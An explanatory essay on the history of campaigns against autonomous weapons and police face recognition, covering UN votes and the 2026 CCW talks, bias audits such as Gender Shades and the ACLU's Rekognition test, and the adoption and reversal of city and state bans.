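Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, was studying the issue before it became well known. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she asked why human rights and disarmament organisations take up some problems and ignore others that seem just as serious, and concluded that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Their staff consider how bad a problem is, but also who is raising it, whether other respected groups are interested, and how it would fit with their existing work and reputation. Noel Sharkey and three colleagues had founded a committee on robot arms control in 2009, but the large organisations mostly kept away from a cause that sounded like science fiction. After Human Rights Watch adopted it in 2012, a global coalition formed within months.

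Alston's experience supports her account. He raised robotic weapons at the General Assembly two years before *Losing Humanity*, with the authority of a UN post, but with little result. However, armed drones became far more prominent in those two years, which may also have drawn governments' attention, and the Pentagon wrote its directive without any help from Human Rights Watch. The gatekeepers' role therefore explains the speed of the UN campaign better than why governments noticed the technology at all.

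Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) that campaigners against autonomous weapons were using the wrong strategy. Several of the organisations involved had won bans on landmines and blinding lasers, and they reused what had worked: a simple message about a horrible weapon, an appeal to the law that protects civilians, and a demand for a complete prohibition. But autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes with a software update, rather than a distinct object like a landmine. Landmines had also maimed many thousands of people by the time campaigners acted, while autonomous weapons had no comparable victims. Rosert and Sauer thought it risky to rely on civilian casualties as an argument, because better machines might reduce them. They recommended appealing more to human dignity and asking for a general duty to keep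 weapons under human control.

In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch argued that existing treaties on weapons, human rights and the environment already contained most of what a new one would need, including duties that could apply to a technology's use as well as bans on objects. The campaign's demands were also changing. Şerif Onur Bahçecik's *Civil Society Responds to the AWS* (2019) traced how its network grew and its framing of the issue shifted. By 2025 the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, was asking for a treaty that would ensure "meaningful human control over all weapons systems" and ban only some of them. It also uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for technology that reduces people to data, an idea close to the dignity argument that Rosert and Sauer favoured.

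The change seems to have made the campaign easier to join. By 2020, about 30 governments had called for a ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the coalition counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. Comparing the two figures overstates the growth, because the second includes governments that were only open to negotiating. Framing also seems to explain only part of the outcome. The coalition revised its message roughly as its critics advised and won over many more governments, but the CCW still could not start negotiations because the few governments that objected had a veto and an interest in the weapons.

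Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts made a different criticism in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They examined 28 air-defence systems, which detect incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with little human help. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three aircrew. Operators may have only seconds to decide and little idea of how the computer reached its conclusion, so they tend to trust it. Bode and Watts argued that each increase in automation had lowered the level of human control that armed forces considered acceptable, without any debate at the UN. Diplomats and campaigners were discussing future robots, which let governments say that autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while the use of existing systems was setting the real standard.

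*Losing Humanity* discussed automatic defences, but as forerunners of the weapons it proposed to ban. Leaving them out of the ban was practical, since few navies would agree to give up the guns that protect their ships from missiles. These systems also fire mostly at objects, which raises fewer moral problems than targeting people. Horowitz and Scharre saw long experience with automated weapons as a reason to define human control realistically. Bode and Watts instead concluded from much the same history that human control over these systems had often failed.

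The distinction between present and future weapons has since become less clear. Countries are "already developing and using" autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The General Assembly votes

Frustrated by the CCW, supporters of a treaty turned in 2023 to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, although Computer Weekly notes that Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding. That October, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. A few weeks later, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United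 Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

The full Assembly has adopted a resolution every year from 2023 to 2025.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the secretary-general on governments' views |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York, open to every country |
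| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | That CCW members finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |

The number of supporting states has hardly changed since 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports almost the same level of support for the 2026 resolution. The opponents have changed more. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, joined Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against the third, while China abstained.

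A vote for one of these resolutions is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because none of them started negotiations. But the resolutions gave the subject a second venue in New York, where the 2025 talks included countries that don't belong to the CCW. The votes also made it harder for the objectors in Geneva to claim that opinion was evenly divided.

### The missed deadline of 2026

The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026. The day before, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats feared American and Russian opposition would prevent any agreement. The members did agree, but on a less substantive text than most of them wanted.

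The Washington Post later obtained documents from the final day and spoke to three people with knowledge of it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarised the Post's findings in Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. In a closed session, without UN cameras or outside observers, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards. These included requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably and that a person review AI-identified targets before an attack. The two countries each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted clauses resembled rules in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, which suggests that the United States objected less to the duties than to other countries having a say in them.

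Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report understated delegates' progress but was still good enough to start negotiations. More than 70 governments agreed that the group's work was a sufficient basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

The decision fell to the review conference in Geneva. It opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and a clear majority supported the proposal.

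*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports match his account of the outcome. By Thursday evening, objectors had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the supporters began to make concessions, offering first a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone from the text.

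The final text gives the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, but doesn't say whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the failure to start negotiations and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Every deadline set by the phrase's supporters has passed, and it still isn't in a treaty, but the ICRC now uses it, and governments take the ICRC far more seriously than the group that coined the phrase.

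Løvold thinks that governments serious about protecting people will have to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did over landmines. There are enough of them to do this, and they now have a draft to start from. A treaty without the military powers might still stigmatise the weapons, but governments would have to give up hope of binding those powers, a hope that has kept many of them in the CCW talks since 2013.

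Presidents Trump and Xi, the leaders of two of those powers, met in Shenzhen that month, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. No written statement from the talks recorded the agreement, whereas in November 2024 the White House had put in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted people to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, being involved in a decision is a much lower standard than controlling it. An operator who presses "fire" every time the computer prompts them to would meet the lower standard.

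## Face recognition tests and the first bans, 2016 to 2020

The campaign against autonomous weapons had no casualty figures to show diplomats, but outsiders could gather evidence on face recognition because American police had been running searches with it for more than a decade. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers and civil liberties groups counted the searches and tested the software. By the end of 2020, more than a dozen US cities had banned their own departments from using the technology.

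Opponents of face recognition made two arguments, and many campaigners made both. The first was that the software was biased, because it made more mistakes on women and people with dark skin. The second was that the surveillance was wrong even if the software never made a mistake, because it would let the police identify and follow anyone in public. A company can answer the first argument by improving its product, but it can answer the second only if it stops selling the product to the police.

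### Half of American adults

On 18 October 2016 a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, based on a year-long investigation that included more than 100 records requests to police departments. Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016) estimated that police could run face recognition searches on photos of over 117 million American adults, about one in two. The number was so high because at least 26 states let the police search driver's licence photos, including those of people they had never arrested. The estimate does not show how many people the police questioned or arrested because of a search.

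Police had few rules on face recognition, and no state had passed a comprehensive law on its use. In Pinellas County, Florida, the sheriff's system ran 8,000 searches a month on the photos of seven million drivers, and officers could search without reasonable suspicion. Garvie and colleagues found 52 agencies that had used face recognition, only four of which had a public policy on it.

Garvie and colleagues cited research suggesting that face recognition software was less accurate on Black people, who were probably also overrepresented in arrest-photo databases because police arrested them more often. Two major companies admitted that they did not test for racial bias. The researchers also warned that live scanning of street cameras would "redefine the nature of public spaces". Yet they considered police use of the technology inevitable and said they did not aim to stop it. They wanted laws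 requiring reasonable suspicion before a search, a court order before most searches of licence photos, and regular tests for accuracy and bias, and attached a model bill.

Georgetown gave civil rights groups advance copies of its report before the launch, according to The Intercept (2016), and dozens of groups signed a joint letter. Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016) named a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman among those calling for reform on the day of the launch. A Maryland legislator proposed a bill, but the first city ban came two and a half years later.

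### What Gender Shades measured

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, gave the bias argument its best-known numbers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. They ran the photos through the programs in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

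| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ (China) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column might think all three products worked tolerably well for everyone. To check whether poor photos from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photos were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. They found much the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

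The three programs guessed a person's sex from a photo, whereas police use face recognition to decide whether two photos show the same person. A program could be bad at one task and good at the other. Buolamwini and Gebru made this clear and called for further tests of face matching. The New York Times headline was "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", so it is unsurprising that many readers missed the distinction.

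### Twenty-eight members of Congress

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was marketing its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police. Nearly 70 organisations and a group of Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling it to police, but Amazon continued.

On 26 July the ACLU published *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018), which described an experiment that had cost the group $12.33. It had loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Amazon's Rekognition software and searched them for every member of the House and Senate. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, including Ruben Gallego and the civil rights leader John Lewis, with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two fifths of the false matches, so the software misidentified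 roughly one in ten members of colour and one in twenty-five white members.

Those are small numbers, and the software may not be the only cause of the difference. If the arrest photos included a disproportionate number of Black people, Black members of Congress had more potential lookalikes in the database. Real police databases probably have the same imbalance, so Black people would still face a higher risk of false matches when police used the software.

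Amazon objected that the ACLU had left Rekognition's similarity threshold at the default of 80. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score out of 100 and returns the pairs that score above the threshold. Suppose the police have a blurred picture of a burglar. His old arrest photo scores 93 against it, and photos of two strangers score 84 and 88. A threshold of 80 returns all three people, while a threshold of 99 returns none and misses the burglar. If the police have never arrested him, the lower threshold returns only the two strangers and the higher one returns nobody. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and no setting eliminates both unless every pair of photos of the same person scores higher than every pair of different people.

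The size of the database also affects how many people are misidentified. The ACLU's search involved more than 13 million comparisons, and the software made a false match in only about one of every half a million, but that was enough to misidentify five percent of Congress.

*Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018) reported an Amazon spokesperson's statement that an 80 percent confidence threshold was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company guided police to use at least 95 percent. The next day, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) raised the figure to 99 percent. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, added that police almost always used the software to narrow a search, with people reviewing the results. Amazon also reran the test on a larger set of photos and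 reported no misidentifications.

The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon had moved its recommended confidence threshold from 80 to 95 to 99 percent in 48 hours. In June 2017, Amazon had published instructions for searching arrest photos at a threshold of 85 percent, written with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. ACLU staff also found an example on Amazon's website that used 80 percent to verify people's identity.

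Amazon was right that 80 was a poor setting for police work, and the test cannot measure how often a careful police force would accuse the wrong person. But nothing required the police to be careful. A spokesman for the Washington County sheriff told the news site Gizmodo in early 2019 that the office did not use a threshold. Human review is also a weaker safeguard than Wood implied. Garvie and colleagues had cited a study in which people without special training misjudged possible matches about half the time. Amazon's report of no false matches also does not show how many genuine matches a threshold of 99 would miss.

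The choice of faces mattered to the campaign at least as much as the error rate. Members of Congress, including some who had just been listed as false matches, demanded a meeting with Amazon's chief executive.

### What the companies fixed

Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies they tested, and had sent them the results about seven weeks before publication. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, then a student at the University of Toronto, ran the same parliamentary photos through the three companies' updated programs and two other companies' programs. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three updated programs had improved most on darker-skinned women, for whom error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's gap in error rates between its best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, while IBM's was still almost 17.

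Amazon and Kairos, a small company, were not in the first study, and their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4 and 22.5 percent. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that being named in public pushed the companies in the first study to act, although the evidence is imperfect because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017.

Wood objected again in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software and had treated guessing a person's sex as a substitute for matching faces. He was right that the two tasks are different, but Amazon sold both, and poor results on one were a good reason to test the other independently.

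*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, in October 2019 on photos of 80 celebrities. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems could now tell men from women almost perfectly, with gaps between groups of half a percentage point or less. Clarifai's, which no published audit had covered, had a gap of 19 points. When the task was to guess a person's age to within eight years, Microsoft's and Amazon's systems had gaps of about 29 points. The two companies seem to have fixed only the task that outsiders had tested.

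Several bills proposed using such tests as a condition for approving the technology. Raji and colleagues, including the designers of the best-known test, advised against this. They warned that a good score on one set of photos could make a harmful use look safe. The parents in the invented school case faced this problem when they complained of errors and then got a more accurate camera.

### San Francisco's ban, from draft to vote

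San Francisco, the first city to ban face recognition, largely ignored error rates. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traced the city's review of surveillance to the case of Denise Green, a Black woman whose car a licence-plate reader had mistaken for a stolen one. Six officers stopped her and forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city later paid $500,000 to settle lawsuits over the stop. The mistake did not involve face recognition, but the ACLU used it in 2018 to warn of what Rekognition might do.

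Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced San Francisco's ordinance in January 2019, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), which campaigns for limits on federal power. Most of an undated early draft, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology*, covered surveillance technology in general, from licence-plate readers to gunshot detectors. It required city departments to get the board's approval, with a public report on costs and civil rights, before they bought or used any of it. A single clause made it unlawful for departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition at all.

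The draft justified the ban on the grounds that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". It predicted that face recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. The final ordinance contains the same sentence. Neither version's findings mention error rates, and the ban would apply even to a perfectly accurate system.

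Four more supervisors had signed on by 6 May, when a committee amended the text (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019). The board approved it 8 to 1 on 14 May. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Catherine Stefani, who cast the only opposing vote, thought the amendments had not resolved her concerns about public safety.

Supervisors made further changes for the second vote a week later. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) allows departments to receive face recognition results by accident if they did not ask for them and they record the fact. It exempts federally regulated areas of the airport and port, and lets the district attorney and sheriff set the rules aside for investigations if they explain why in writing. Private companies and residents could still use the technology. The law's definition of face recognition covers phones that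 unlock by recognizing their owner's face. In December, the supervisors amended the law to let departments acquire and keep the technology under certain conditions.

When San Francisco voted, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, were already considering bans, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Somerville passed one in June, Oakland in July and Berkeley in October. Several more Massachusetts cities and towns did the same over the winter, and Boston joined them in June 2020. That September, Portland, Oregon, went further by also banning private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

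### Whether the error tests triggered the bans

Most of the text of San Francisco's ordinance came from an older campaign. Since 2016 the ACLU had been asking cities to adopt laws under which elected councils, rather than police chiefs, decide which surveillance technology to buy. The student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress reported that Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, had helped write similar ordinances for Oakland, Berkeley, Davis, Palo Alto, Santa Clara and the regional rail system. Peskin therefore had a tested model, much as Kingdon's theory of the policy stream would predict.

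The face recognition ban was new. Oakland and Berkeley had passed general surveillance laws without one in 2018, and both amended their laws to add it in 2019. The error tests appeared in the little more than a year between and may have prompted the change. But the ACLU's revelations about Amazon's sales to police and the protests by Amazon's employees came in the same period, and they were as much about surveillance as about errors. These influences are especially hard to separate because the ACLU of Northern California both ran the Rekognition test and belonged to the coalition behind San Francisco's ordinance.

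Officials gave the tests little credit for the bans, and San Francisco's findings do not cite any of them. Raji and colleagues were among the testers and had good reason to claim a victory, but they credited the bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville to coordinated campaigns such as the ACLU's drive for local control. San Francisco was also an odd place to start if accuracy was the main worry, because its police department was one of only two agencies Garvie and colleagues had found that made purchases conditional on accuracy.

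Most likely, the tests helped make face recognition the surveillance technology that people worried about most, while the local-control campaign supplied the law and the organisation to pass it. There isn't enough evidence to say whether the tests changed the date of any vote.

In California, campaigners timed a test to coincide with a pending bill. In August 2019, while the state's 120 legislators were considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras, the ACLU repeated its Rekognition experiment on them and reported 26 false matches, including Phil Ting, the bill's author. Ting had introduced the bill in February, so the test did not prompt it, but the test gave his colleagues a personal reason to pay attention shortly before they voted. The governor signed a three-year ban that October.

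### A law that Microsoft wanted

Washington State instead adopted a law in March 2020 that required companies selling face recognition to let outsiders test it for accuracy and unfair bias. Microsoft, which has its headquarters there, had been calling for regulation since July 2018, and its president, Brad Smith, had proposed this requirement in December 2018. The law's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft.

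The law lets state and local agencies use face recognition if they publish a report on how they will use it, train their staff and have people review decisions with serious consequences. If independent tests find unfair differences between groups, the company that supplies the software must produce a plan to correct them within 90 days. The police need a warrant to track someone continuously or identify people in real time, except in emergencies and some searches for missing people. The ACLU's Washington branch opposed the bill and asked for a moratorium.

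| Law | Main objection to face recognition | Main remedy | Effect of perfectly accurate software |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, May 2019 | It endangers civil rights and allows constant monitoring | Ban on use by city departments | None: the ban would stay |
| Somerville, June 2019 | It makes biased errors and allows constant monitoring | Ban on use by city departments | The ban would stay, with one fewer reason for it |
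| Washington State, March 2020 | Uncontrolled use could produce errors and abuse | Tests, human review and some warrants | Products would pass the tests, but police would still need warrants |

Washington's law mostly treats bias as a fault to find and fix, but its warrant rule also responds to the surveillance argument. Its general approach is closer to *The Perpetual Line-Up* than San Francisco's ban is, since Garvie and colleagues also wanted to regulate police use rather than end it. However, they would have been stricter about everyday searches, requiring police to have reasonable suspicion before running one.

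The case for the bans sometimes rested on bias and errors rather than surveillance. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in a headline that Oakland had acted "citing bias concerns". Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, told councillors in June 2020 that he did not want the technology until it was fully reliable, and pointed out that as a Black man he could be misidentified himself. A better product could remove Gross's objection, but the digital rights group EFF had argued after San Francisco's vote that face recognition would still be dangerous even if companies corrected the errors.

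### June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Protests against police racism spread across the United States. Within three weeks of Floyd's death, the three best-known American companies in face recognition had changed their policies, although the technology had played no part in the killing.

On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. On 11 June Microsoft said that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law. Microsoft had not been selling it to them, so it gave up less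 than Amazon did.

No major new error test had appeared that spring, and Amazon had spent almost two years rejecting the old ones, so the protests are by far the most likely reason for the timing. Floyd's death was a focusing event for police racism in general, and it made selling to the police far more embarrassing than it had been in 2018. The earlier campaigns had already tied this particular product to racism and proposed a moratorium as the remedy.

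The companies had also shifted attention to Congress, where Buolamwini (2019) had already cited both *Gender Shades* and the re-test in testimony to a House committee. Members had also introduced several bills. Late in June 2020, a group of Democrats proposed to halt federal use of face recognition and withhold some federal money from states and cities that kept using it. The group included Senator Edward Markey, whom Rekognition had matched with an arrest photo in 2018. Congress had not passed any of these bills by the end of the year, when Amazon's pause had about five months left.

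## What became of the face recognition bans, 2020 to 2026

In May 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its pause on police use of Rekognition, which had been due to end that June. Governments also kept passing bans. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, Minneapolis followed in February 2021, and Virginia restricted the technology statewide that spring. But by the end of July 2022, Virginia and New Orleans had both let their police use it again.

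### Virginia replaces its ban with a test score

Virginia's 2021 law stopped local and campus police, but not the state police, from buying or using face recognition unless the state legislature expressly authorised it. The trade news site Biometric Update wrote that this condition alone made exceptions unlikely.

In March 2022, eight months after Virginia's ban took effect, legislators voted to lift it. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the bill would let police use face recognition to identify someone they reasonably suspected of a crime, as well as victims, witnesses and unidentified bodies. They still could not use it for surveillance or monitoring. The bill became law on 27 April with support from 54 delegates and 27 senators, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and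 What They Mean* (2022).

The association, which lobbies for makers of security equipment, argued in *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement* (2022) that "sweeping bans" had caused problems nobody had foreseen, and that narrower rules could address specific worries about privacy or accuracy. It cited Portland, Oregon, where, four months after the city's ban took effect, the mayor had to ask the public and other agencies for help identifying people.

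Virginia's legislators addressed concerns about accuracy by setting a minimum test score for face recognition software. LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022) permits only software that has scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and that shows "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

A true positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, but not how often it returns a stranger when that person isn't there. The clause on variation between groups might cover some of these false matches, but it doesn't define "minimal" with a number.

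In a joint letter opposing the bill, ACLU of Virginia (2022) argued that NIST's tests did not reflect how police use the technology in the field, and that the bill left police departments to report their own misuse. Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* added that the technology would make people more afraid to speak and protest, however accurate it became. The article also described the 2021 law as a temporary ban. If legislators also saw it as temporary, the bill that followed a year later was less of a reversal than it seems.

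The ban did leave behind some public reporting. Police chiefs must now publish annual figures on their use of face recognition, and the 2022 law ordered the state review that became the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025).

### Murders and live alerts in New Orleans

In New Orleans the main argument for loosening the ban was crime. The city led the country in murders halfway through 2022, according to Security Sales & Integration's *New Orleans Reverses Facial Recognition Ban Amid Rising Murder Rate*, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell wanted the technology back. On 21 July the council voted 4 to 2 to loosen the ban. Police Magazine (2022) reported that the new ordinance let police request face recognition when investigating violent crimes. Officers were to use it only as a last resort, according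 to the magazine Bolts.

The police soon went much further. A non-profit called Project NOLA collects video from over 5,000 cameras on private property, whose owners pay it a yearly fee. Its head told NPR that he had added live face recognition in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2025). The software searched video from more than 200 cameras for wanted people, and an app alerted officers' phones to possible matches. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. By then the police had used it for at least two years and had paused it in April after the Post started asking questions, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025).

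Under the 2022 rules, an officer starts with a crime and a picture and tries to identify the person in it, whereas a live system checks everyone who walks past against a list of wanted people. The ACLU pointed out that American police had almost always used the technology in the first way. It also cited emails suggesting that New Orleans officers kept using Project NOLA's system after the pause.

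The council then considered authorising live recognition, which would have made New Orleans the first American city with a formal programme of this kind. Council member Oliver Thomas withdrew the proposal after several postponements. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that his mayoral campaign said the proposal needed more study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement. A newspaper investigation had restrained the police more than the council's rules had. Biometric Update reported that in December 2025 the live alerts were still suspended and the 2022 rules still applied.

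### Where the bans held, and whom they don't bind

San Francisco, Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, kept their bans when New Orleans loosened its own. But a ban on a city's own departments does not stop its detectives from asking other agencies for help. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run five searches, none of which produced a match.

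City bans do not bind federal agents. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that staff at several federal agencies, including the FBI, had run about 60,000 face recognition searches before anyone required them to take training. In 2025 immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street by their faces. Illinois claimed in a January 2026 lawsuit that they had used it more than 100,000 times. A federal rule that took effect in December 2025 also lets border officers photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the country.

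Congress has not passed the face recognition moratorium that Senator Markey and his colleagues proposed in 2020, so an immigration officer in San Francisco can scan a passer-by's face even though a city police officer may not.

### Did better software weaken the case for bans?

In December 2019 NIST published the largest study yet of how face recognition performs on different groups. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photos. Unlike *Gender Shades*, it tested face matching.

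When the software compared two photos, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. On American arrest photos, algorithms developed in the United States had the highest false match rates for American Indians. Some algorithms from Asian countries showed no large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training photos explain part of the difference. When the software searched a large database, false match rates were highest for Black women, though a few of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap between groups.

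Campaigners could now cite a government study that confirmed racial bias in many products, while the industry could point to products that had largely overcome it. NIST has continued its tests, and the leading algorithms now miss the right person in well under one percent of searches with good-quality arrest photos, even in databases of millions. False match rates still differ between groups, including for many products that are very accurate overall.

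The known wrongful arrests involved poor police work as well as poor matches. In January 2020 Detroit police accused Robert Williams, a Black man, of stealing watches and arrested him in front of his wife and daughters. Software had matched a dim security image with his old driver's licence photo, and a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photos. The police held him for about 30 hours. In 2022 a sheriff's office in a parish next to New Orleans obtained a warrant for Randal Reid after software matched him with a thief on video. Reid lived in Georgia and said he had never been to Louisiana, but he spent nearly a week in jail.

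By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted eight such arrests in the United States, most of them of Black people, and found that police had often skipped basic checks such as verifying alibis. That is tiny compared with the number of searches, but the true total is unknown because police don't always tell defendants that software led to them. Better algorithms should reduce these mistakes, although officers may check a match less carefully if they think the software is nearly always right. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, a safeguard that would still be useful with much better software.

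Greater accuracy makes the surveillance argument stronger, because a network that constantly confuses people is not much use for following anyone. An accurate one could give the police a list of everyone who entered a mosque or a union office last month.

The American cases only partly support the idea that better accuracy undid the bans. Virginia's law shows that legislators who worry about bias may accept a test score in place of a ban. But New Orleans changed course during a surge in murders, and would probably have done so whatever NIST had found. San Francisco justified its ban by concerns about surveillance and has kept it, though the city's liberal politics may explain this equally well. Even Virginia kept a ban on using the technology for surveillance, so the surveillance argument still influenced the law there after the general ban ended.

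### How the European Union came back to a ban

In January 2020 Reuters obtained a draft policy paper from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which suggested banning face recognition in public areas for up to five years. The civil liberties group Statewatch republished part of the Reuters report as *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*. The law firm Slaughter and May quoted the draft as proposing three to five years, while officials worked out how to assess the technology's effects. But the officials who wrote the draft already worried that a ban might hold back the technology, and preferred to concentrate on enforcing existing data protection law.

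According to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a later draft dropped the idea of a blanket ban and left bans to national governments, but still described face recognition as prone to inaccuracy and a risk to privacy. The Commission published the final paper on 19 February without a ban. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2020), noted that this followed objections from "various stakeholders" to the leaked version. The objections may have contributed to the change, but the Commission had preferred a different approach from the start.

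The Reclaim Your Face coalition tried to revive the ban with an official EU petition. It registered the petition on 7 January 2021, according to *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, and began collecting signatures in February. The European Commission summarized the petition as asking for a permanent end to "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that could lead to mass surveillance. Statewatch (2021) explained that a million signatures from at least seven countries would have obliged the Commission to respond and the European Parliament to hold a debate.

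The Reclaim Your Face petition closed on 1 August 2022 with 78,092 signatures, less than eight percent of its target. Almost 30,000 came from Germany, where the campaign had a particularly active network. In *How do we make a change?*, the campaign still claims to have put the topic on the political agenda.

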